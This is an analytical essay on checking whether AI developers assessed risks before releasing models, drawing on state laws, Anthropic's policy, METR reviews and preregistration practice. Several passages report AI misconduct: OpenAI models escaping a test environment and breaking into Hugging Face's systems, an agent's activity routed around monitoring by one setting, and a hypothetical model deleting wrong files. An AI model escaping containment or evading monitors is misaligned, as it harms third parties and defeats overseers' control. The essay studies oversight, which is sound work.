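California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither law covers a model trained with less, however capable it is. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The relevant passages of the two laws are almost identical (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

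The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. In the report, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that California has the same rule.

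The assessment has to exist by the day of release because the developer must summarize it. But a company could begin it the week before, long after committing to the release. If Halden were large enough for these laws to apply, it would comply by publishing its system card on 6 May, regardless of its contract of 10 April.

Another provision, closer to the deployment decision, requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they review their risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. New York can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, the laws set no minimum standard for these frameworks. A reviewer can check whether a company kept a commitment that its chief executive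 will approve a release only after receiving the full assessment, whereas there is almost nothing to check in a statement that the company considers safety throughout development.

New York also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer has followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company may lawfully publish an argument that it assembled after a decision, but it would take a legal risk by claiming that the argument had guided the decision. Proving that claim false would usually take internal records, which the law mostly doesn't require the company to keep.

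The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, and others must show compliance by other means. Under its safety chapter, a signatory must judge the risks acceptable before it goes ahead, and must write a model report before it puts the model on the market. The report goes to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, and can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version first.

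The model report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed. No other rule discussed here requires a developer to describe a particular release decision to a regulator at the time of the decision. A company can still sign a contract before it writes the report, but once a regulator has the report, an investigator can compare its account of the decision with the company's emails.

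### Internal use

The American laws treat internal use separately. In New York, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Letting the company's own staff use a model does not count as deployment. Under this definition, the dispute over Mythos Preview's launch partners would depend on whether they were mainly using the model or evaluating it.

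Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. In New York, the summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, and in California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services. California lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules while the bill was pending, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

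A model could go from first internal use to public announcement in the three months between two summaries. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, but that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after its staff began using it.

Even so, the summaries are useful evidence because the state holds a copy that the company cannot alter. If a developer later claimed that it had recognized a risk by March, the office could check what it had filed that spring. The public could not check this, because New York exempts the summaries from requests under its public records law. The office may share them with other government bodies, including the attorney general.

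The rules give little guidance about what goes into such a summary. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which information about internal use a developer should disclose. Delaney and colleagues recommend that whenever a company begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a report arguing that the model is safe. This would create a dated record of the company's reasoning when the risk begins, but no law requires it.

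### How long the records must last

When a New York developer removes text from a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This requirement covers only the final document, not the drafts, messages, minutes and test logs behind it.

American auditors must keep evidence that contradicts their conclusion and a record of how they settled disagreements. Neither state requires anything similar of AI developers. The EU Code comes closer. Its signatories must keep descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. However, the company writes the test descriptions itself, and they are not the raw output.

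### Anthropic's own procedure

Anthropic's policy specifies who sees an argument, and in what order, in more detail than the state laws do. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's specialists draft each risk report and other staff are asked to look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment, then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

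If Anthropic keeps these papers, a reviewer could see which objections the two executives had received when they approved the report, and whether anyone answered them. The policy sets no period for keeping them.

This also makes it harder to add a late argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, because the board and the Trust must also approve any report in which Anthropic relies heavily on that claim. Under a similar rule, Halden's press office could not have used that argument in July without the company's directors taking responsibility for it.

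These steps apply to the periodic reports, though, and Anthropic may release several models between two of them. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has analyzed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The policy does not state that the company must finish the analysis before deciding to deploy. The officer's duties imply that order, since they include approving deployments on the basis of the risk assessments. They also include reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. At Halden, an officer with that duty would have had to look at the contract around 10 April, when a written opinion would be most useful to a reviewer, but Anthropic's policy does not require the officer to write one.

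Anthropic's 30-day deadline for riskier internal models still runs from the company's own determination. New York's rule on safety incidents avoids that weakness. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that one has happened or learns facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe so. A reviewer can work out the deadline from when the developer learned those facts, even if it was slow to classify them as an incident.

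Until July, all staff with regular clearance received each final risk report unredacted. They now receive a version with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. Having that many readers makes it hard to alter a report quietly afterwards, and they can report breaches of the policy anonymously. But most of them see only the final text, so they can't testify to what an earlier draft contained.

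Anthropic's changelog dates the new wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to 26 May 2026, but does not date the first proposal. The board's papers should contain a dated proposal, because the policy requires the chief executive and the officer to propose every change and the board to approve it.

Outside reviewers get a report after the two executives have approved it. Their review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed text that matters to the conclusion. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may require this later. According to thezvi, the Trust had not asked for a review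 of the August 2026 report.

Under its policy, Anthropic will also pay a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not to assess outcomes. Such a reviewer could catch an approval dated after a release, but might have passed the Nimrod safety case, which had every required signature.

### Auditors to come

Illinois has gone furthest in giving outsiders a right to see records. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

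If a developer's framework states that managers review the risk assessment before they decide, an auditor testing compliance has a good reason to ask for the assessment, the approval and the dates of both. New York's original bill also required yearly audits, but lawmakers dropped them in the amended version, as Cooley explains. The original bill also required developers to adopt safety protocols before a release, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

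### What Anthropic showed METR

Until those audits begin, voluntary reviews are the best evidence of what outsiders can learn. METR's review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is among the best documented, because METR published its dates and terms.

| Date in 2026 | Exchange |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic publishes the risk report |
| 6 March | Anthropic gives a small METR team a nonpublic supplement, and the two sides begin to discuss it in a shared Slack channel |
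| 25 March | METR sends a list of its disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft of its review |
| 27 April | METR sends two finished versions, one on the report as it stood and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections |
| 8 May | METR publishes both |

The review started ten days after Anthropic had published its conclusion and after it had released the model, so the review could correct the record but could not have influenced the release.

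The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants. METR saw only summaries of those follow-up conversations. METR also had material from its earlier review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

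With this access, METR could compare Anthropic's published claims with some of the material behind them, and so found the missing survey answer. It could also check how the survey had framed its questions and compare the internal critics' objections with the final text. METR (2026) had versions of the sabotage report dated 11 February and 3 March, so it could see how Anthropic had changed its argument. Both date from after the model's launch, so the comparison shows how Anthropic responded to criticism but not how it reached its decision.

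METR's list of materials includes no record of the release decision, no contracts, no logs of who first had access to the model, and no draft of the risk report from before publication. From these materials, METR could not establish when Anthropic's managers received the survey results or whether they had committed to the release by then, and it could not check for itself what was said in the follow-up conversations. METR set out to judge whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, reasoned well and reached the right conclusion, not to investigate these questions.

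The 2025 arrangement was better in one respect, because Anthropic shared drafts of the risk report itself for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An outsider who holds dated drafts can later prove what the company had written at that stage. But the report covered models already in use, so the drafts could not show what anyone had argued before release.

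Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's 2026 review, a power it had because both sides were still testing the process. A nondisclosure agreement let the company remove sensitive information as well. It used neither power. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so the public could have noticed if a veto had blocked it. METR wants future companies to be able to redact reviews but not veto them.

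If a developer could secretly veto reviews, readers would see only the ones it approved, just as a selective list shows only some test results. Anthropic allowed a review that called its evidence inadequate, which is good evidence that it did not filter that review.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used and monitored those models. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the public report. Until a company approved which of its information could appear, it could withdraw without METR disclosing that it had. The companies could also redact or anonymize their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the removal was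 highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The bigger limitation for establishing the order of events is that METR was assessing the risk from each company's AI agents over one month, not reconstructing any release decision.

### Which decision did DeepMind's safety case support?

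Outsiders can also review a safety case with almost no access. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe such a review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end.

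The reviewers read the safety case alongside DeepMind's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as exploratory research. They therefore recommend that reviewers seek an explicit statement of a safety case's purpose and the decisions it is meant to support.

Without that statement, a reviewer can't begin the counterfactual test. If the document was research, its date relative to the launch hardly matters, and calling it post hoc would be unfair. If DeepMind relied on it to approve the launch, the reviewer needs to know when the approvers received it. A company that leaves the purpose unstated can also present the document as research when critics attack it and as a justification when regulators ask for one. Nothing in the review suggests that DeepMind has done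 this, and the reviewers praise the company for publishing the argument.

Several of their other requests would produce useful dated records:

- A definition of the harm that the case rules out. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.
- A description of the system and where people will use it. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
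- The period for which the case holds, and the observations that would end it. If a company writes these down in advance, a reviewer can later check whether it reconsidered when one of them occurred.
- The developer's own view of which parts are weakest.
- A statement that further evidence exists when the company withholds it, with an explanation of the part it plays in the argument.

The reviewers also advise forming an independent judgement on some questions, such as how the system could cause harm, before reading the developer's answer. This protects a reviewer from the distortion Russo found in people who already have a favorite.

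A single round of comments took the reviewers about four person-months. Halden's team had thirteen days after reaching its conclusion before the contract was signed. A review of that depth could affect a release only if it started during development, and the reviewers don't settle how to fit it into commercial schedules.

### Assessors inside the company

Reviewers who already work on site have less to reconstruct. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that developers give independent evaluators access similar to employees', usually in the company's offices. They compare this arrangement to resident inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

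Charnock and colleagues suggest sharing many records that METR's review lacked: records of deployment decisions, safety cases, board minutes, unredacted reports, and information about how the company decides that a model is safe for internal use. Evaluators could also interview staff, read internal messages and attend meetings. Charnock and colleagues expect meetings to show whether people follow the written process when making deployment decisions.

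An evaluator present on 10 April could have noted that Halden had signed the contract before its hacking tests were finished. The note would have been an outside record, made at the time by someone with no reason to make the account more favorable to Halden.

Neither of the two pilots so far examined a decision to release a model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its AI agents, and found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had planned two days on site and needed six. They could not query the model involved or directly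 access the relevant infrastructure data.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised them employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have a continuous presence and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that the company have no right to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But their minimum covers only the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended, so a company could meet it without ever showing an evaluator how it decided to launch a model.

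Access to decision records also brings problems. Board minutes and incident reports may become easier for courts to demand once a company has shared them, so its lawyers may resist. Employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places that evaluators can't see, which is what Judge Kleinfeld feared would happen with officials who recorded their preferences. Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may also grow reluctant to criticize them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' off-site coworkers periodically review their findings.

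### Which records each test needs

The last column covers only the rules described above. A company may have to keep some of these records for other reasons, such as a lawsuit.

| Test | Records it needs | Does a current rule secure them? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evidence arrive before the commitment? | Contracts, launch plans, and the date each result reached someone who could stop the release | No. Anthropic's officer reviews major contracts but need not record the result |
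| Did approval come before access? | Dated approvals and server logs showing each group's first access | Only in part. Transparency reports must give the release date, and Illinois auditors may be able to ask for the rest from 2028 |
| Had the approver read the evidence? | Distribution lists, minutes, and comments on particular results | Mostly not. EU signatories must describe how they decided, and Anthropic's approvers must receive the internal criticism |
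| Did claims grow stronger without new evidence? | Dated drafts that show who edited them | No. New York and California protect only text removed from published documents |
| Did the company publish all the tests it planned? | Test plans, and the results of every run, including failed and abandoned ones | In part. EU signatories must keep descriptions of their tests for ten years |
| Did the standard change to fit the results? | Old and new thresholds, the reasons for the change, and the date of the first proposal | Largely. New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but not the date of the proposal |
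| Did the company assess a model before using it internally? | The assessment and the time of first internal use | Only in part. State offices receive periodic summaries in confidence |
| Are the dates genuine? | Copies held outside the company, or trusted timestamps | Only for documents that the company publishes or files. No rule requires timestamps |

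## Can the order be fixed in advance?

A reviewer who arrives after a release has to reconstruct the order of events from whatever records survive. A company can make this much easier by writing a dated plan, before it runs any tests, that lists the tests it will run and the results that would stop the release. Researchers call such a plan a preregistration.

The plan gives the reviewer something to compare with the final argument, as a trial's protocol does for the published paper. The company can still change its mind, but anyone who has both documents can see what it changed, and it has to explain why.

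Medicine, psychology and forensic science have all tried versions of this idea. In each field, people have found ways around it.

### Registered trials and switched outcomes

Drug trials usually measure many outcomes, such as deaths, pain and days in hospital. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each of 12 independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore often report a success for a useless drug. Replacing or dropping planned outcomes without saying so is called outcome switching, and it happened in the gabapentin papers.

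In 2004, a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials entered in a public registry by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Registries date each entry, and some, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, keep earlier versions.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether journals enforced these plans. They examined all 67 trials that five leading journals published in six weeks of late 2015. For each trial they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, a registry entry, and compared its outcomes with those in the paper. If the paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported. This rule follows CONSORT, a reporting standard that all five journals were listed as endorsing.

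The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | Editors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
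| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | Left the trials' authors to reply and gave no view of its own |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Called the letters repetitive and short on detail |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | Published a critique of the project and cautioned readers against its assessments |
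| *The BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | Issued a formal correction for one trial but not the other |

The figure of 58 may overstate the problem, since one missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count. Only 13 trials left out a planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also did not judge whether the changes made the treatments look better. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a later check of trials in gastroenterology and liver journals, examined this and found that the change favored a statistically significant result in 32 of the 56 trials whose primary outcome had changed.

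Plans can be wrong, and pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", as the editors at *Annals* argued, but the project had accepted every change that authors declared. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A researcher with three plans can point to whichever one fits the results, much as Halden could timestamp two opposite memos.

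### Plans registered late

Some researchers register a trial only after it has begun. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined 176 trials without proper advance registration that the journal received between 2019 and 2021. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, a median of 193 days after the first patient enrolled. Journals published 155 of the 176, and only 24 of those papers acknowledged the registration problem.

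Starting in 2021, *The BMJ* asked authors whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of the 72 who answered and had registered late, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, since American law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls. But only about one in ten late registrations had a delay that short, so the rule can't explain most of them.

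Blanco and colleagues took the enrollment date from the manuscript, not the registry, because some authors change the date in the registry. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, found such changes by reading the registry's history. Almost 2% of trials registered in 2015 were originally registered late, but within five years their start dates had been changed so that they appeared to have been registered on time. None of the resulting publications mentioned the change. Start dates often move for ordinary reasons, so a changed date does not prove an attempt to deceive.

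A reviewer of an AI release should check that the date on a test plan agrees with a date from a separate source, such as the first entry in the test server's log, and ask for the plan's earliest version as well as its latest.

### Deciding before the results exist

Psychologists began to preregister their studies in large numbers in the 2010s. The journal *Psychological Science* put a badge on papers whose authors had posted a plan, but nobody reviewed the plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the first 38 of these plans in *Comparing dream to reality*. They had to exclude 11, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

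Two raters compared each of the other 27 plans with the published study on six points, including sample size, rules for excluding participants and analysis. They recorded no deviation when in doubt and let the studies' authors comment. Two studies had followed their plans completely and one had disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each contained at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed.

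Many deviations were harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, accidentally recruited 81 and disclosed it. But a reader who sees only the badge can't tell a harmless deviation from a serious one. Researchers also have a reason to stay silent about deviations. In a survey titled *Registered report*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage their credibility, and 17% of those who had preregistered reported that problem. Reviewers who punish every disclosed change will therefore see fewer changes disclosed. Judge Kleinfeld made the same point about officials and the written record.

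A stronger format, the Registered Report, removes much of the incentive to cheat. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data.
2. Reviewers criticize the plan, and the researchers revise it.
3. If the editors approve, they promise to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results sensibly.
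4. The researchers run the study and submit the full paper, with any unplanned analyses labeled as such.
5. Reviewers check it against the plan, but may not reopen the question or methods because they dislike the result.

If Registered Reports work, they should contain more failed hypotheses than ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of a sample of psychology papers. Chambers and Tzavella report that 4% of the ordinary papers failed to confirm it, compared with 56% of the Registered Reports. Psychologists are unlikely to predict their results correctly 96% of the time, so much of the gap probably comes from researchers hiding failures or rewriting hypotheses to match the data in ordinary papers.

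Part of the gap may come from what people choose to study. Researchers who know that a journal will publish any result are freer to test ideas they doubt, and the format may attract more careful researchers. Many also use it to repeat earlier studies. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, a preliminary version of the comparison, Scheel counted 42 replications among 68 Registered Reports and none among the ordinary papers. The share of positive results was 36% for the replications and 54% for the other Registered Reports. Leaving out the replications shrinks the gap with ordinary papers from 53 percentage points to 42.

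O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched Registered Reports with ordinary papers from the same journals and period, and counted every hypothesis, not just the first. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report had full or partial support, against 78% in an ordinary paper. The gap is still large, but this comparison can't rule out that researchers bring their riskier ideas to Registered Reports.

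Some journals also weakened the format by not requiring researchers to make the approved plan public. In 2018, only half of 70 journals that offered Registered Reports had this requirement, so readers of the others had to trust that the editors had checked the plan. The original guidelines at *Cortex*, one of the first journals to adopt the format, omitted the requirement, and later adopters copied them. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 87% of journals with published policies required the plan to be public.

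### Preregistering after the results are known

A researcher can also run the study, look at the data and then post a "plan" that predicts the results. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that this will be easy to conceal and that badges will encourage it, because people start to pursue the badge for its own sake. This is a prediction, and successful frauds are hard to count.

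Reviewers have two ways to check whether a researcher wrote the plan after seeing the data. *SPARKing* proposes comparing the plan's timestamp with those of the raw data files, but notes that this fails if the researcher withholds the files or resets a computer's clock, as Deloitte's auditors did. If the data existed before the study, their timestamps can't show when the researcher first saw them, so *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* recommends asking whoever holds the data when they gave the researcher access.

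AI developers could turn this second check into a safeguard. An outside laboratory could write the pathogen questions for Heron and hand them over only after receiving Halden's plan. Halden then could not have seen Heron's answers to those questions before writing the plan, though it could still have tried similar questions of its own.

### Hiding the suspect from the examiner

Preregistration fixes the criteria, but someone still has to interpret the results. Forensic scientists have worked on this problem. In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. The Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. An examiner who has studied a suspect's print can start to see its features in a smudged print from the scene.

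*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which fingerprint examiners judged pairs of prints they had judged before, this time after being told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. The prints were the same, so the added information must have influenced at least some of those changes, though examiners may also be inconsistent without such information.

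Sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the examiner studies the print from the scene alone and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise the first analysis only within limits and must document any revision. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of evidence, in which experts start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A pathologist, for example, examines the body before reading anything else about the case.

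Some practitioners object that context helps experts reach the right answer. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites a reply by Bill Thompson, whose mathematical model of forensic decisions showed that irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to accept weaker matches. Sequential unmasking accommodates part of the objection by giving examiners the relevant information later.

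The main weakness in practice has been that only some crime laboratories restrict what their examiners know. An examiner could also defeat the procedure by making the first record so vague that any later conclusion would fit it. The experiment with repeated prints suggests a way to catch bias that leaves no trace in the file, by giving the same people the same evidence without the story and checking whether their answer changes.

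### A protocol for a model release

Halden could combine these methods for Heron. Here is how the spring might have gone.

1. **Seal the criteria.** In February, before anyone tests Heron, the biology team lists every test, the number of runs, the reasons for which it may discard a run and the pass marks. It sends one final version to an outside party, with a trusted timestamp.
2. **State the result that would stop the release.** Volunteers will attempt a harmless ten-step laboratory procedure, some with Heron and some with only a library. If those with Heron complete on average at least two more steps, Halden will not sell the model until it has added safeguards and passed a new test. The chief executive signs this before the tests.
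3. **Record a provisional judgment.** The assessors interpret the results and send their conclusion to the same outside party before anyone tells them about customers, contracts or launch dates.
4. **Log every later change.** Each entry gives the date, the old and new versions, who proposed the change, what that person had already seen, the reason, and the result under the old rule.
5. **Publish the comparison.** The system card reports every planned test, including failed and abandoned ones, and somebody outside the launch team checks it against the plan.

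Part of Halden's log might look like this.

| Date | Change | Proposed by | What that person had seen | Reason | Result under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Replace one of the ten steps | Biology team | No results | A supplier stopped selling the material | None yet |
| 26 March | Discard three volunteers' results | Biology team | All results | The software crashed during their sessions | Heron adds 0.8 steps with them, 0.6 without |
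| 27 April | "Probably adds little" becomes "adds little" | Launch manager | All results and the contract | None given | Not a change of rule |

The change on 3 March could not have been a response to the results. The change on 26 March could have been, but a reviewer can check the crash reports. Heron stays well below two extra steps either way. The reviewer should spend most of their time on the entry for 27 April.

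Keeping assessors ignorant of the launch date will be difficult at a real company, where the whole office may be talking about it. Halden could give the raw results to outside specialists instead. If that isn't possible, the assessors could write down what they already know about the launch alongside their judgment, so that a reviewer knows what might have influenced them.

A stopping result also means little if the company can't afford to stop. Halden's contract of 10 April could have allowed it to delay delivery without penalty if Heron reached the stopping result. The Ninth Circuit judges thought NOAA could have put a similar condition in its whaling agreement.

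Companies could evade the protocol by choosing a result that no model would ever reach. Registered Reports partly address this problem with positive controls, which check that a test can detect an effect when there is one. Halden could give a few volunteers an expert's written instructions instead of Heron. If even these volunteers didn't complete at least two more steps than the library group, the test could hardly have stopped a dangerous model.

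Halden can't copy the most powerful part of a Registered Report, the promise that a bad result won't count against the researchers, because a company shouldn't release a dangerous model the way a journal can publish a failed study. But Halden can promise in advance to publish the safety findings whatever they are, and to judge the assessors by how closely they followed the plan rather than by whether the release went ahead.

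### When the tests go out of date

AI developers have a good objection to fixing criteria in advance. Models improve so quickly that a test may be useless within months, so a company that must stick to the criteria it set in February could end up using a test that no longer measures anything. This happened to Anthropic's automated research tests with Claude Opus 4.6, and the company fell back on its staff survey. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* similarly points out that a strict reading of preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty plan, and that departing from the plan may make their conclusions more valid.

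A plan can still change if the company dates and explains each change. Medical journals already have this rule on paper. Under CONSORT, researchers may replace an outcome during a trial as long as they report the change and give reasons, and COMPare criticized only those who didn't. Under a similar rule, Halden could replace a saturated test the day it noticed the problem.

This reply is weaker for changes that people make after seeing the results, because a company under pressure can nearly always find a reason for them and may sincerely believe it. Dating the change shows a reviewer that the risk exists but doesn't remove it. Standard Registered Reports are stricter. Researchers may make only minor changes to the approved plan, and *Practical routes to preregistration* notes that even these need the editor's approval. A company could similarly require approval from someone with no stake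 in the launch date.

Much of the difficulty disappears if the plan covers what happens when a test stops working. Halden could write in February that if Heron scores too high for a test to rule out a dangerous ability, the company will assume that Heron has the ability until other evidence shows otherwise. It could also specify that evidence in advance. If it plans to fall back on a staff survey, it can choose the question, who will answer it and how many worrying answers would count as a failure. The test may still go out of date in May, but the company will have decided how to respond before it has a result to defend.

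## How should a reviewer weigh the signs together?

Most records contain conflicting signs. A company may loosen a threshold after one bad test result, then withdraw a feature two days later because of another. A reviewer can use likelihood ratios to combine such signs. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, so it measures how far the observation should shift an undecided reader's view.

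### Egret's five weeks

Halden's next model, Egret, can operate a customer's computer by itself. The dates and all the probabilities that follow are illustrative.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Managers set the launch for day 30 |
| 10 | Partner companies get access |
| 20 | Egret completes 14% of the tasks in a test of breaking into networks; the limit is 10% |
| 22 | Halden raises the limit to 15% |
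| 23 | An engineer starts the first draft of the safety argument |
| 24 | Halden withdraws a feature for tidying folders, because a test showed Egret deleting the wrong files |
| 28 | The chief executive signs off |
| 35 | Halden publishes the safety argument, five days after the launch |

The reviewer compares two explanations. Either Halden assembled the argument post hoc, or the argument informed the decision while Halden could still change it.

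Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, show political scientists how to reason this way about single events, and they insist that the rival explanation be specific. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Halden's late first draft would likewise look damning if we compared it only with a team that writes everything down at once, but many honest teams write late, and the rival explanation has to include them.

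The reviewer starts from even odds. For each sign, the reviewer asks how surprising it would be if the first explanation were true, and then if the second were.

| Sign | Probability if post hoc | Probability if the argument informed the decision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft after partners had access | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Threshold loosened after a miss | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Feature withdrawn because of a test | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

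The last row gives a committed company a 0.2 chance of withdrawing the feature, because even a company that ignores its safety tests may fix something that would embarrass it.

The product is 1 × 2 × 8 × 0.4 = 6.4, so the odds are 6.4 to 1 that the argument was post hoc. That is a probability of 6.4 ÷ 7.4, or about 86%.

### What the 86% depends on

The loosened threshold contributes more than the other two signs, and the 0.05 assigned to it is a guess. If developers often revise thresholds for good reasons, and about 13% of honest releases would include a change like Halden's, the ratio falls from 8 to about 3, the product to 2.4, and the probability to about 71%.

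Halden and its reviewer might agree about everything else in the record and disagree only about this number. Fairfield and Charman concede that explicit figures are partly arbitrary, so they see finding such disagreements as one of the best uses for them. The two sides could then check how often Halden has changed a threshold in releases where no test had gone badly.

Even odds are a choice too. Fairfield and Charman recommend them as a neutral starting point, but they also suggest trying several.

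| Starting probability of post hoc assembly | Result if the threshold's ratio is 8 | Result if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 21% |
| 20% | 62% | 38% |
| 50% | 86% | 71% |

A reviewer who has examined nine honest releases by Halden might reasonably start near the top of the table and end up doubting that Egret's argument was made after the fact.

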